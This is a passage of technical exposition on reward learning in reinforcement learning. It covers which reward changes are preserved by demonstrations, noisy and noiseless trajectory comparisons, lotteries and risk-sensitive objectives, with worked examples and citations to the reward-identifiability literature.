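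The same goes for training an agent with an entropy bonus of fixed size. Replacing $R_1$ with $R_4$ halves the weight of the bonus relative to the reward, and the trained agent explores less. Any fixed term added to the reward raises this issue, including the penalty developers use to keep a language model close to the original during tuning.

A learner can imitate an expert in an unchanged environment without learning a reward, by copying the observed action probabilities directly, which is called behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that, computing requirements aside, learning a reward is preferable when a few features describe the expert's reward but the expert's policy is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

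Finding the best policy or ranking policies does not require knowing the scale of the reward, so softmax demonstrations at an unknown temperature are sufficient for either task, as long as the rest of the noise model is right.

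## Ranking trajectories the same way

A learner does not have to infer a reward from an agent's choices. It can also ask a person to judge trajectories, by scoring each one or by picking the better of two. Two rewards $R$ and $R'$ can agree about trajectories in four ways:

- Exact returns: every trajectory has the same return under both rewards.
- Noisy comparisons: a judge who sometimes errs, and errs less often when the gap in return is larger, picks each trajectory over each other one with the same probability under both.
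- Noiseless comparisons: the two rewards put all trajectories in the same order.
- Lotteries: the two rewards put all probability distributions over trajectories in the same order, by expected return.

The ranking includes only possible trajectories that begin in a starting state. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward preserve each kind of agreement. The last column of the table lists the rewards in the running example that agree with $R_1$ = (3, 2, 0).

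| Agreement about | Permitted changes | Agrees with $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | Zero-initial shaping | None |
| Noisy comparisons (Boltzmann, known $\beta$) | $k$-initial shaping | $R_5$ |
| Lotteries | $k$-initial shaping, positive scaling | $R_4$, $R_5$ |
| Noiseless comparisons | At least $k$-initial shaping and positive scaling, often more | $R_3$, $R_4$, $R_5$ |

All four also permit a mask of unreachable transitions, because these transitions do not appear in any trajectory being compared. None permits successor redistribution among possible outcomes, because moving reward from one outcome to another changes the returns of individual trajectories.

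The lottery ordering leaves much less of the reward unknown than the policy ordering does. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 400 rewards, the policy ordering fixes only 29 dimensions. If there is one starting state and every transition is possible, the lottery ordering fixes 389, and only the 10 potentials and the scale remain free.

### From returns back to rewards

Why does agreement about returns leave nothing but shaping? Suppose that $G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - k$ for every trajectory from a starting state, with the same constant $k$ throughout. Take any state $s$ and any possible trajectory $\xi$ that begins there. Some path $\zeta$ of $n$ steps leads from a starting state to $s$, and following $\zeta$ and then $\xi$ gives a return of $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi)$. The same formula holds for $G'$, and the two totals differ by $k$, so

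$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The right-hand side does not involve $\xi$. All trajectories from $s$ therefore show the same difference, which we can call $\Phi(s)$. If $\xi$ begins with the transition $(s, a, s')$, separating its first reward from the rest gives

$$\Phi(s) = R(s,a,s') - R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s').$$

Rearranging this gives potential shaping. In a starting state, the path $\zeta$ can be empty, so $\Phi = k$ there and the shaping is $k$-initial. If the returns are exactly equal, then $k = 0$.

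In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate describe shaping and positive scaling together as exactly the affine transformations of the return, which multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant. With general shaping, the added constant can vary with the starting state. To preserve the ranking of trajectories with different starting states, it must be the same for all of them.

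Zero-initial shaping can still move reward from one step to another. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and every episode enters a middle state on its first step and leaves it on its second. A reward of 9 for entering the middle state and a reward of 10 for leaving it both give a return of 9, so we can't tell from a person's scores for whole episodes which step was rewarded.

Judgements about parts of episodes can. Skalse and colleagues also consider trajectory fragments, which are finite stretches that may begin in any state. A single transition is a fragment of length one, so exact scores for all fragments reveal the reward of every possible transition. Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal just as much if one of the options is an empty fragment, with return zero. If the judge prefers the transition $(s,a,s')$ to nothing with probability $p$, then

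$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This requires that a person can say whether one step is better than no step, which is an odd question in many tasks.

### Noisy comparisons

In the standard model of a fallible judge, the probability of preferring $\xi_2$ to $\xi_1$ is

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi_2 \text{ over } \xi_1) = \frac{\exp(\beta G(\xi_2))}{\exp(\beta G(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta G(\xi_2))}.$$

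This is the same Boltzmann formula that softmax agents use to choose actions. The logarithm of the odds equals $\beta(G(\xi_2) - G(\xi_1))$, so the error rate determines the size of the gap. Under $R_1$ with $\beta = 1$, the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 88% of the time. Under $R_3$ the figures are 88% and 73%. Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory determines all the returns relative to the reference, but not the return of the reference itself, so $k$ may take any value. If $\beta$ were unknown, the scale would also be undetermined.

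A learner also needs to know the form of the noise. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study a general link function, which turns the gap in return between two trajectories into a probability of preferring the better one. They prove that if the link function is unknown, the data may not determine the optimal policy, even when there are only two candidates.

For example, suppose $a$ always gives a reward of 1, while $b$ is a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.3 (a win) and otherwise 0 (a loss). The average reward of $b$ is 0.9, so $a$ is better. A Boltzmann judge with $\beta = 1$ prefers the win to $a$ 88% of the time, $a$ to the loss 73% of the time, and the win to the loss 95% of the time. The data would be the same if the win gave 5 and the judge's accuracy rose more slowly with the reward gap: 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at 4 and 95% at 5. In that case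 $b$ would average 1.5 and be the better choice.

The theorem also assumes that the judge sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) drops this assumption. Its judge sees only some observations and compares the returns they expect given what they saw. Any change to the returns that leaves these expectations the same therefore has no effect on Boltzmann comparisons.

Suppose $a$ always gives a reward of 3, and the reward for $b$ depends on a fair coin that the judge never sees. The judge wrongly believes that the coin lands heads three times out of four. The judge then expects 3 from $b$ whether the rewards are 4 for heads and 0 for tails, or 0 for heads and 12 for tails. The true averages are 2 and 6, so $a$ is optimal in the first case and $b$ in the second. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases, even if the learner knows exactly what the judge believes.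 If the judge knew that the coin was fair, any change to the reward that the comparisons could not detect would preserve the true average, so a planner could ignore it.

### Lotteries

A judge who never makes mistakes can still reveal the sizes of the gaps between options if the options include gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* to put numbers on preferences. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique up to positive affine transformations.

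We need only the uniqueness part, with the return as the utility. Let $\xi^+$ be a trajectory with the highest return and $\xi^-$ one with the lowest (both exist when states and actions are finite and $\gamma < 1$). If all returns are equal, there is nothing to show. Otherwise, every trajectory $\xi$ has a break-even probability $p$ at which getting $\xi$ for certain is exactly as good as getting $\xi^+$ with probability $p$ and $\xi^-$ otherwise:

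$$G(\xi) = p\,G(\xi^+) + (1-p)\,G(\xi^-).$$

A second reward that ranks all lotteries the same way must have the same break-even probability for $\xi$, so $G'$ satisfies the same equation. The position of each trajectory between the best and the worst is therefore the same under both rewards, and

$$G'(\xi) = c\,G(\xi) + d, \qquad c = \frac{G'(\xi^+) - G'(\xi^-)}{G(\xi^+) - G(\xi^-)} > 0.$$

By the derivation above, multiplying the return by $c$ corresponds to positive scaling of the reward, and adding $d$ corresponds to $k$-initial shaping with $k = -d$.

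The lotteries include many that no policy can produce. For example, a lottery can put all its weight on winning a gamble, but a policy that takes the gamble will sometimes lose. Every policy produces some distribution over trajectories, so rewards with the same lottery ordering always have the same policy ordering.

### A coin flip that noiseless rankings miss

Without the noise or the gambles, only an order of trajectories from best to worst remains. This order may not be enough to identify even the best policy.

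In a variant of the three-action task, $a$ always gives a reward of 3, $c$ always gives 0, and $b$ gives 4 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Heads and tails lead to different terminal states, so the reward can depend on the outcome. A second reward function gives 10 for heads instead of 4 and is otherwise the same.

| Reward | $b$, heads | $a$ | $b$, tails | $c$ | Average for $b$ | Optimal action |
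|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $a$ |
| Changed | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | $b$ |

The order of the four trajectories is the same in both rows. A learner that sees only this order cannot distinguish the two rewards, and if it learns the second, its planner chooses an average of 2 over 3. A less favourable coin makes the loss much larger. If heads comes up once in a hundred times, the true average for $b$ is 0.04, but a learned reward of 1,000 for heads would raise that average to 10 without changing the order of the trajectories. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) likewise proves, in a model of how language models learn to choose between strategies, that unlimited noiseless comparisons can leave the result far from optimal.

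All the comparisons in the other rows of the first table reveal the change. A lottery that gives heads or tails with equal probability is worse than $a$ under the original reward and better under the changed one. A Boltzmann judge with $\beta = 1$ prefers heads to $a$ 73% of the time when heads has a reward of 4, and about 99.9% of the time when it has a reward of 10.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives −10 half the time and a positive reward the other half. The risky action is optimal if the positive reward is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, the positive reward ranks first, 0 second and −10 last. Knox and colleagues relate this to the distinction in economics between ordinal utility, which only orders outcomes, and cardinal utility,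 which also measures the gaps between them and can therefore explain choices under risk.

No general description is known of the reward changes that a noiseless ranking permits. Skalse and colleagues show that it always permits $k$-initial shaping, positive scaling and the mask, and note that in some environments it permits more. In the original three-action task, it permits any change that keeps the three returns in order, and only 13 orders are possible, counting ties. In other environments, coincidences restrict the reward much more.

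Their bounds for fragments show how much can depend on such coincidences. The only changes to the reward that can preserve a noiseless ranking of fragments are masks and increasing transformations that keep zero at zero. In the three-action task, all of these preserve the ranking, so $R_1$ and $R_3$ rank fragments identically. But in a task with one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and $1 + \gamma$, taking the first action twice gives a return of $1 + \gamma$, the same as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only their scale can change.

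### Deterministic environments

The coin flip misleads the planner because an agent cannot choose how the coin lands. If every action has only one possible outcome, a noiseless ranking of trajectories does determine the optimal actions in every state.

To prove this, take two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way, and let $s$ be any state. Some path $\zeta$ of $n$ steps leads to $s$ from a starting state. If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are two continuations from $s$, then

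$$G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi_1) \ge G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi_2) \iff G(\xi_1) \ge G(\xi_2).$$

The order of the full trajectories thus determines the order of the continuations, and the same continuations from $s$ are best under both rewards. In a deterministic environment an agent can follow any continuation, so $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the highest return of any continuation that begins with $a$. An action is therefore optimal in $s$ exactly when some best continuation begins with it, so both rewards have the same optimal actions in $s$.

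With chance in the transitions, $Q^\star(s,a)$ is an average over continuations, and their order does not determine how the averages compare.

The policy ordering can still differ in a deterministic environment, as it does for $R_1$ and $R_3$, because a randomised policy makes the trajectory random even when the environment doesn't.

In a deterministic environment, each action has one possible successor, so successor redistribution can change rewards only for transitions that never happen. If there is also a single starting state, all shaping is $k$-initial. Exactly the same reward changes then preserve the policy ordering and the lottery ordering.

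### Short segments and lucky outcomes

The proof for deterministic environments uses complete trajectories. In practice, people often compare short segments of equal length, and Knox and colleagues show that such comparisons can fail to identify the optimal policy, even in deterministic environments.

In a small version of an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can finish at once with a reward of $-2$, or take a longer route of two steps with equal rewards. Whether each of those two steps gives $-0.5$ or $-1.5$, it is better than the step that gives $-2$, so a person comparing single steps would rank them the same way in both cases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the longer route has a return of $-0.95$ in the first case and $-2.85$ in the second, so it is worth taking only in the first. Knox and colleagues extend the construction to segments of any fixed length.

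Boltzmann noise resolves some of this ambiguity but not all of it. If the learner adds a constant to every reward, the totals of two equally long undiscounted segments change by the same amount, so the probability of preferring either one stays the same. But in a task that can end early, the constant can change which policy is optimal. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. If 2 is added to the reward for each step, the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

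They also question whether people judge trajectories by adding up rewards at all. Someone may dislike the purchase of a lottery ticket even when the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people compare segments by regret, the total shortfall of the actions taken:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = -\sum_t A^\star(s_t, a_t).$$

This is the undiscounted form. In the coin-flip task under the original reward, $b$ has a regret of 1 whichever way the coin lands, and $a$ has none. A judge who ranks by regret therefore prefers $a$ even to a flip that came up heads. If the reward for heads is 10, $b$ has no regret, $a$ has a regret of 2, and the preference reverses. Knox and colleagues prove that under this model even noiseless comparisons identify the optimal policies, because the segments with zero regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions.

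This assumption requires the judge to know which actions are optimal, or at least to behave as if they do. Knox and colleagues tested the model on online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared segments from a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched human preferences better. However, the game's transitions were deterministic, so the experiment does not show how people judge a bad gamble that paid off. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can affect which they judge.

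### Ranking every conceivable trajectory

The rankings so far have covered only trajectories that can happen. If the judge also ranks trajectories that the environment rules out, the rankings provide much more information.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rewards on state-action pairs and all infinite sequences of such pairs, in any order and from any start. If $\gamma \ge 0.5$ and two rewards rank all these sequences the same way, they prove that $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. As with lotteries, an affine relation between returns means $k$-initial shaping and positive scaling. In this setting the shaping is simply an added constant. To see this, repeat one pair $t$ forever. Its return is $R(t)/(1-\gamma)$ under each reward, so

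$$R_1(t) = b\,R_2(t) + (1-\gamma)\,a.$$

A ranking of trajectories can reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards even without gambles, because discounting weights rewards at different times much as a gamble weights outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose the agent in the three-action task could return to the start and choose again forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Choosing $b$ every time has a return of 20 under $R_1$ and 10 under $R_3$. Choosing $a$ six times and $c$ ever after has a return of about 14.1 under both. The two reward functions therefore rank these sequences differently, even though they rank the single choices in the same order.

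The proof makes this exact. Give each step $t$ its discounted weight $\gamma^t$, so that the weights of all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma \ge 0.5$, we can pick a set of steps whose weights add up to any target between zero and this total. Go through the steps in order and include each one whose weight still fits in what remains of the target. This never leaves too much for later, because the weights after step $t$ add up to

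$$\gamma^{t+1} + \gamma^{t+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{1-\gamma} \ge \gamma^t,$$

where the inequality holds exactly when $\gamma \ge 0.5$. A sequence that uses only two pairs can therefore divide the total weight between them in any proportion.

Skalse and Abate finish with a geometric argument, but the reasoning about lotteries also works. Let $h$ be the pair with the highest reward under $R_1$ and $l$ the pair with the lowest. (If all rewards are equal, every sequence ties under both reward functions and the result is immediate.) For any other pair $t$, some proportion $q$ satisfies $R_1(t) = q R_1(h) + (1-q) R_1(l)$. A sequence of $h$ and $l$ in which $h$ has a share $q$ of the weight ties with repeating $t$ forever under $R_1$. The two must then also tie under $R_2$, so $R_2(t) = q R_2(h) + (1-q) R_2(l)$. Every reward therefore keeps its relative position between the lowest and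 the highest, as every return did for lotteries.

Collecting such a ranking would be difficult. Wang and colleagues allow comparisons only between trajectories that the agent has generated, because people may find it hard to judge artificial ones. If the ranking covers only possible trajectories, the theorem can fail badly. In Skalse and Abate's example of a tree-shaped environment, where each path ends at its own leaf and all later rewards are zero, the returns can change in any way that keeps their order. In an environment with one state, however, every sequence is possible and the theorem applies in full.

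### The condition on the discount

If the agent discounts the future steeply, later steps weigh too little to balance an early difference, and the theorem fails. Take one state, $\gamma = 0.1$ and three actions with rewards (0, 0.3, 1). Suppose two trajectories first differ at some step. The difference in reward there is at least 0.3, while everything afterwards can make up at most

$$0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \cdots \approx 0.111.$$

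The earliest difference therefore decides every comparison, as the first differing letter does in a dictionary. The same is true for the rewards (0, 0.4, 1), where the smallest gap is 0.4. Both reward functions produce the same dictionary order, so they rank all trajectories identically.

The two rewards order policies differently. For example, one policy always takes the middle action, and another takes the best action 35% of the time and the worst otherwise. The first averages 0.3 per step under one reward and 0.4 under the other, while the second averages 0.35 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

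Skalse and Abate leave open whether $\gamma \ge 0.5$ is strictly necessary. The exact threshold is 1/3 when there are three or more state-action pairs, so their condition is not necessary. We can scale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and let $x$ be one in between.

If the discount factor is below 1/3, all the later steps together can offset less than 1/2. If $x$ is also close enough to 1/2, the earliest difference between two trajectories always determines which ranks higher, so slightly different values of $x$ give the same ranking.

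If two sequences use only the best and worst pairs after their first step, their rewards at each later step can differ by −1, 0 or 1. When the discount factor is at least 1/3, choosing these differences one after another, much as before, can produce any discounted total between −1/2 and 1/2. If $x \le 1/2$, some sequence that starts with the middle pair ties with one that starts with the worst pair. If $x > 1/2$, one ties with a sequence that starts with the best pair. Either tie determines $x$, so the affine relation follows.

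In practice neither threshold matters much, since, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 0.9 or more.

### Equal values, different risks

Two rewards can also rank all policies the same way but rank trajectories differently. In the earlier example, the coin gives 4 on heads and 0 on tails. Swapping the two payoffs leaves the average for $b$ at 2, so no policy's value changes. But the trajectory with heads, which ranked above $a$, now ranks below it, and the trajectory with tails now ranks above $a$.

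Even when transitions are deterministic, shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories if they start in states with different potentials.

A third version of the coin pays 2 on both sides. It keeps the average return for $b$ but reduces the variance from 4 to 0. The three versions are interchangeable to an agent that maximises expected return, but an agent that also wants to avoid bad outcomes has reason to treat the third one differently.

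Some learning methods keep track of this difference. Distributional reinforcement learning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, models the whole random return $Z^\pi(s,a)$ of an action instead of only its mean. It replaces the usual equation for $Q^\pi$ with

$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z^\pi(S', A'),$$

where $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The textbook names robotics, finance and the control of drones among the fields where the spread of returns matters. A reward learned only up to the policy ordering is not safe to use there, because successor redistribution can create or remove risk while keeping every mean.

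How much more a risk-sensitive agent needs to know depends on its objective. An agent that maximises its worst possible return, or its median return, needs only the order of trajectories, because any increasing transformation of the returns preserves the order of these statistics. In the coin-flip task, the worst outcome of $b$ is 0 whether heads gives a return of 4 or 10, so a worst-case planner picks $a$ in both cases.

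Other objectives are sensitive to scale. Economists often model caution with exponential utility, under which the agent maximises the average of $-e^{-\alpha G}$ for some $\alpha > 0$. Adding a constant to all returns multiplies this average by a positive number, so it doesn't change the agent's choice. Doubling all returns has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, which makes the agent more cautious. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent prefers a fair coin flip for 10 or 0 (average −0.684) to a sure 3 (−0.741). If all returns are doubled, it prefers the sure 6 (−0.549) to the coin flip (−0.568). Under logarithmic utility, multiplying all returns by a positive constant doesn't change the agent's choice, but adding a constant can. If the agent instead maximises its chance of reaching a fixed target, either change can alter its choice.

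In the coin-flip task, a designer can put the caution into the reward itself and then use an ordinary planner. Suppose heads pays 10, and replace each payoff by its square root. Action $a$ then pays 1.73 and $b$ averages 1.58, so a planner that maximises expected return takes the safe option. The trajectories keep their order, so we cannot use noiseless comparisons to distinguish a cautious judge's reward from a neutral one's.

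This works because each episode ends after one payoff. Skalse and Abate use their theorem on conceivable trajectories to show that it fails in general. Take an agent that prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, and suppose it values a return at $f(G)$ for some increasing, concave function $f$. Because $f$ is increasing, applying it preserves the ranking of trajectories. If some other reward had $f(G)$ as its return on every conceivable trajectory, then by the theorem $f$ would have to be affine when $\gamma \ge 0.5$, and an agent with an affine $f$ is risk-neutral. A single reward function of this kind therefore cannot represent exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or other standard risk-averse utilities.

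A reward function may be unable to capture a risk-sensitive objective, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. The reward depends only on the current step, and some stationary policy always maximises its expected return. In a tree-shaped environment, the current state identifies the whole history, so a designer can assign the right reward to each leaf. That requires knowing the environment in detail, and the resulting reward may encourage different behaviour in other environments. Skalse and Abate recommend using algorithms built for risk-sensitive objectives instead.

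## How the notions relate, and which data suit which use

If one kind of agreement permits only changes to the reward function that another also permits, the first guarantees the second. The table below therefore contains almost the whole partial order. Its last column gives the number of reward dimensions that each kind of agreement fixes in the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 400 rewards, assuming one starting state, no terminal states and no impossible transitions.

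| Two rewards agree about | Positive scaling | Shaping | Successor redistribution | Other changes | Dimensions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | No | Zero-initial | No | None | 391 |
| Noisy comparisons, known $\beta$ | No | $k$-initial | No | None | 390 |
| Lotteries | Yes | $k$-initial | No | None | 389 |
| Entropy-regularised policy, fixed $\beta$ | No | Any | Yes | None | 30 |
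| Policy ordering | Yes | Any | Yes | None | 29 |
| Optimal policies | Yes | Any | Yes | New shortfalls for suboptimal actions | 0, without ties |
| Noiseless trajectory ordering | Yes | At least $k$-initial | If the order survives | Often, depending on the environment | Varies |

All seven also permit any change to the rewards of transitions that never happen.

### The partial order

All the examples in this section use two tasks from earlier sections. In the three-action task, the rewards for $(a, b, c)$ are $R_1 = (3, 2, 0)$, $R_2 = (3, 0, 2)$, $R_3 = (3, 1, 0)$, $R_4 = (7, 5, 1)$ and $R_5 = (8, 7, 5)$. In the coin-flip task, $a$ gives a reward of 3, $c$ gives 0, and the reward for $b$ depends on a fair coin. For $b$, $C_1$ gives 4 for heads and 0 for tails, $C_2$ swaps those two rewards, and $C_3$ gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails.

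Here are the implications, each with a pair of rewards that agree only in the weaker sense:

- The same returns imply the same noisy comparisons. $R_1$ and $R_5$ have different returns but the same gaps between them.
- The same noisy comparisons imply the same lottery ordering. $R_1$ and $R_4$ rank all lotteries alike, but a noisy judge makes fewer errors under $R_4$.
- The same noisy comparisons imply the same entropy-regularised policy. Under $C_1$ and $C_2$ action $b$ averages 2, so a softmax agent behaves identically, but a judge usually prefers heads under $C_1$ and tails under $C_2$.
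- The same lottery ordering implies the same policy ordering. $C_1$ and $C_2$ agree about every policy but disagree about whether getting heads for certain beats $a$.
- The same entropy-regularised policy implies the same policy ordering. $R_1$ and $R_4$ share the ordering but not the softmax probabilities.
- The same policy ordering implies the same optimal policies. Under both $R_1$ and $R_3$ action $a$ is best, but they disagree about whether $b$ beats an even mix of $a$ and $c$.
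- The same lottery ordering implies the same noiseless trajectory ordering. $R_1$ and $R_3$ put the three trajectories in the same order but disagree about that even mix.

The lottery ordering and the entropy-regularised policy are incomparable. $R_1$ and $R_4$ give the same lottery ordering but different softmax policies, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ give the same softmax policy but different lottery orderings. The dimension counts are a poor guide here because, although lotteries fix 389 dimensions and the softmax policy only 30, those 30 include the scale of the reward, which no set of lotteries can determine.

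In stochastic environments, equivalence under the noiseless trajectory ordering neither implies nor is implied by any of the three notions that concern policies. $C_1$ and $C_3$ order the trajectories alike but have different optimal actions, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ agree about every policy but order the trajectories differently. Skalse and Abate found that the notions they studied, which concern policies, form a single chain. They warned that this does not hold in general, and it fails when trajectory rankings are included.

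In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues divide tasks along similar lines, into sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories. They show that each type includes tasks that no reward function can express. Suppose an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the task is to take a different action in each state. No reward function makes only the two acceptable policies optimal, because if both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, and the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. Their policy orderings cover only deterministic policies, so $R_1$ and $R_3$ would express the same ordering in their sense.

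### Matching data to a use

A data source suffices for a use exactly when its equivalence classes are at least as fine as those the use needs. Otherwise, two rewards could fit the same data but give different results, and whichever one the learner returned could be wrong. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest that if we know what the learned reward will be used to compute, that use should determine which rewards count as equivalent.

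Planning generally requires that all rewards that fit the data have the same optimal actions. A planner has to find only one optimal policy, so it is enough for the optimal actions of the learned reward to be among those of the true one. But when two rewards fit the data, either could be the learned reward and either could be the true one, so each set of optimal actions must contain the other, which makes them equal. A learner can manage with less only if it has a good rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

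The next table applies the rule, assuming that data are unlimited, the environment does not change, the model of the demonstrator or judge is correct, and optimal demonstrators take every optimal action. "No" means that the data are insufficient in some environments, but not necessarily all.

| Data | Best policy | Ranking of all policies | Softmax behaviour at a known $\beta$ | Ranking of lotteries |
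|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Softmax demonstrations, known $\beta$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Softmax demonstrations, unknown $\beta$ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons, known $\beta$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons, unknown $\beta$ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons | Only if transitions are deterministic | No | No | No |

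Skalse and colleagues observe that almost every data source suffices for computing an optimal policy, with noiseless comparisons the notable exception. Someone who wants only that policy, and trusts the planner to find it, can choose between demonstrations and noisy comparisons based on cost and realism. The choice matters more if training may stop early, or if the spread of outcomes is important as well as the average. Noisy comparisons do best in the table, but this depends on the assumption that the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

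Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add comparisons between whole policies, as when a judge prefers one agent's behaviour to another's. Noiseless comparisons determine the policy ordering by definition. If the judge instead errs according to the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$, the error rates give the difference in value between any two policies. These differences determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so noisy policy comparisons are exactly as informative as softmax demonstrations.

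Lazzati and Metelli also make two objections to the rule. Except in simple cases, it is hard to check whether all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent for the intended use. And the rule gives only a yes or a no, so it treats a negligible loss and a disaster alike. They propose measuring the loss instead. Let $L(r, x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ (a policy, say) when the true reward is $r$. The learner makes the choice whose worst case is least bad, and its worst-case loss is

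$$\min_x \max_r L(r, x),$$

where $r$ ranges over the rewards that fit the data. They call this number the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

Suppose the coin in $b$ lands heads with probability 0.01, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we know that tails and $c$ have reward 0. Noiseless comparisons show that heads has a higher reward than $a$, and that $a$ has a reward above 0. By the rule, these data don't suffice for planning, because $b$ is the better choice if $a$ has reward 0.005 and heads has reward 1. But $b$'s expected reward is at most 0.01, so a planner that always picks $a$ falls short of the best expected reward by less than 0.01, whatever the true rewards are. A learner that settles on an arbitrary reward function that fits the data may pick $b$ instead, and fall short by 0.89 if the true rewards are 0.9 for $a$ and 1 for heads.

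In other cases, the number shows that the data are inadequate. If an optimal demonstrator always picks $a$ and then $a$ becomes unavailable, a planner has no evidence about which of $b$ and $c$ is better. With rewards between 0 and 1, its best option is to choose each with equal probability, which can still give an expected loss of up to 0.5.

The method needs bounds on the reward, because without them the worst case can be unlimited. The minimisation may also be hard to carry out. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles one family of uses, estimating how much better one given policy is than another.

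### Combining sources

When a learner has two sources of data, only the rewards that fit both remain. If one source is at least as fine as the other, the coarser one adds nothing with unlimited data, although it may still help when data are scarce. If the sources are incomparable, each rules out some changes to the reward that the other allows.

Suppose $C_1$ is the true reward in the coin-flip task. From noiseless comparisons, a learner finds that heads beats $a$, and that $a$ beats tails and $c$, which tie. This implies that $b$ is better than $c$, but doesn't determine whether $a$ is better than $b$. An optimal demonstrator who always picks $a$ shows that $a$ is better than $b$, but not how $b$ compares with $c$. With both comparisons and demonstrations, the learner can rank all three actions, but still can't rank all policies. If we set the reward of $a$ to 3 and the rewards of tails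 and $c$ to 0, the reward of heads could be anything between 3 and 6, and each value gives a different break-even point between $b$ and a mixture of $a$ and $c$.

Together, the lottery ordering and the Boltzmann-rational policy at a known $\beta$ determine $R$ up to $k$-initial shaping, unless all actions tie in every state. Suppose $R'$ agrees with $R$ about both. Because they agree about lotteries, $R'$ is $cR$ plus $k$-initial shaping, for some $c > 0$. Shaping doesn't affect the advantages and scaling multiplies them by $c$, but agreement about the policy requires equal advantages, so $c = 1$. Noisy comparisons with a known $\beta$ would leave the same ambiguity. Knowing $R$ up to $k$-initial shaping is enough for planning with exponential utility, for which neither the lottery ordering nor the policy suffices alone.

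Sometimes a combination removes all the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues point out that Q-values and the returns of whole episodes are incomparable, because Q-values permit redistribution but not shaping, and returns permit some shaping but not redistribution. Suppose two rewards agree about both. Because the returns agree, the rewards differ by a shaping term with some potential $\Phi$. Because the Q-values agree, this term averages zero for every state and action, so

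$$\Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be zero. The two rewards are therefore identical on every possible transition.

Combining two sources in this way depends on the learner correctly modelling how each one arises. If it gets either model wrong, it may rule out the true reward, and perhaps every reward. Skalse and colleagues also caution that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, so they expect combining data from several environments to help more.

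### When the notions coincide

As we saw, the lottery ordering coincides with the policy ordering in a deterministic environment with a single starting state. For the same reasons, noisy comparisons and softmax policies at a known $\beta$ determine the reward equally well in such an environment. The noiseless trajectory ordering falls between the policy ordering and the optimal policies in how much it determines about the reward.

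All the notions form one chain, and the five rewards of the three-action task illustrate every step. $R_5$ differs from $R_1$ only in its exact returns. $R_4$ also differs in its softmax policy, and $R_3$ differs in both of these and in its policy ordering. $R_2$ shares only its optimal policies with $R_1$.

When transitions are random, softmax policies and noisy comparisons of trajectories can differ in how informative they are, even if rewards may depend only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this restriction makes the two equally informative because it rules out redistribution. Skalse and Abate later noted, however, that shaping followed by redistribution can produce a reward on state-action pairs even when neither step does so alone.

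For example, suppose an action leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability and the episode ends one step later. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the potential be 10 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 for arriving at $x$ and nothing for arriving at $y$, and redistribution can replace this with 4.5 for taking the action, wherever it leads. Shaping also subtracts 10 for leaving $x$, which discounting reduces to 9. The return of trajectories through $x$ therefore falls by 4.5, and the return of those through $y$ rises by 4.5. No policy's value changes, so a softmax agent behaves as before, but someone judging trajectories would notice the difference.

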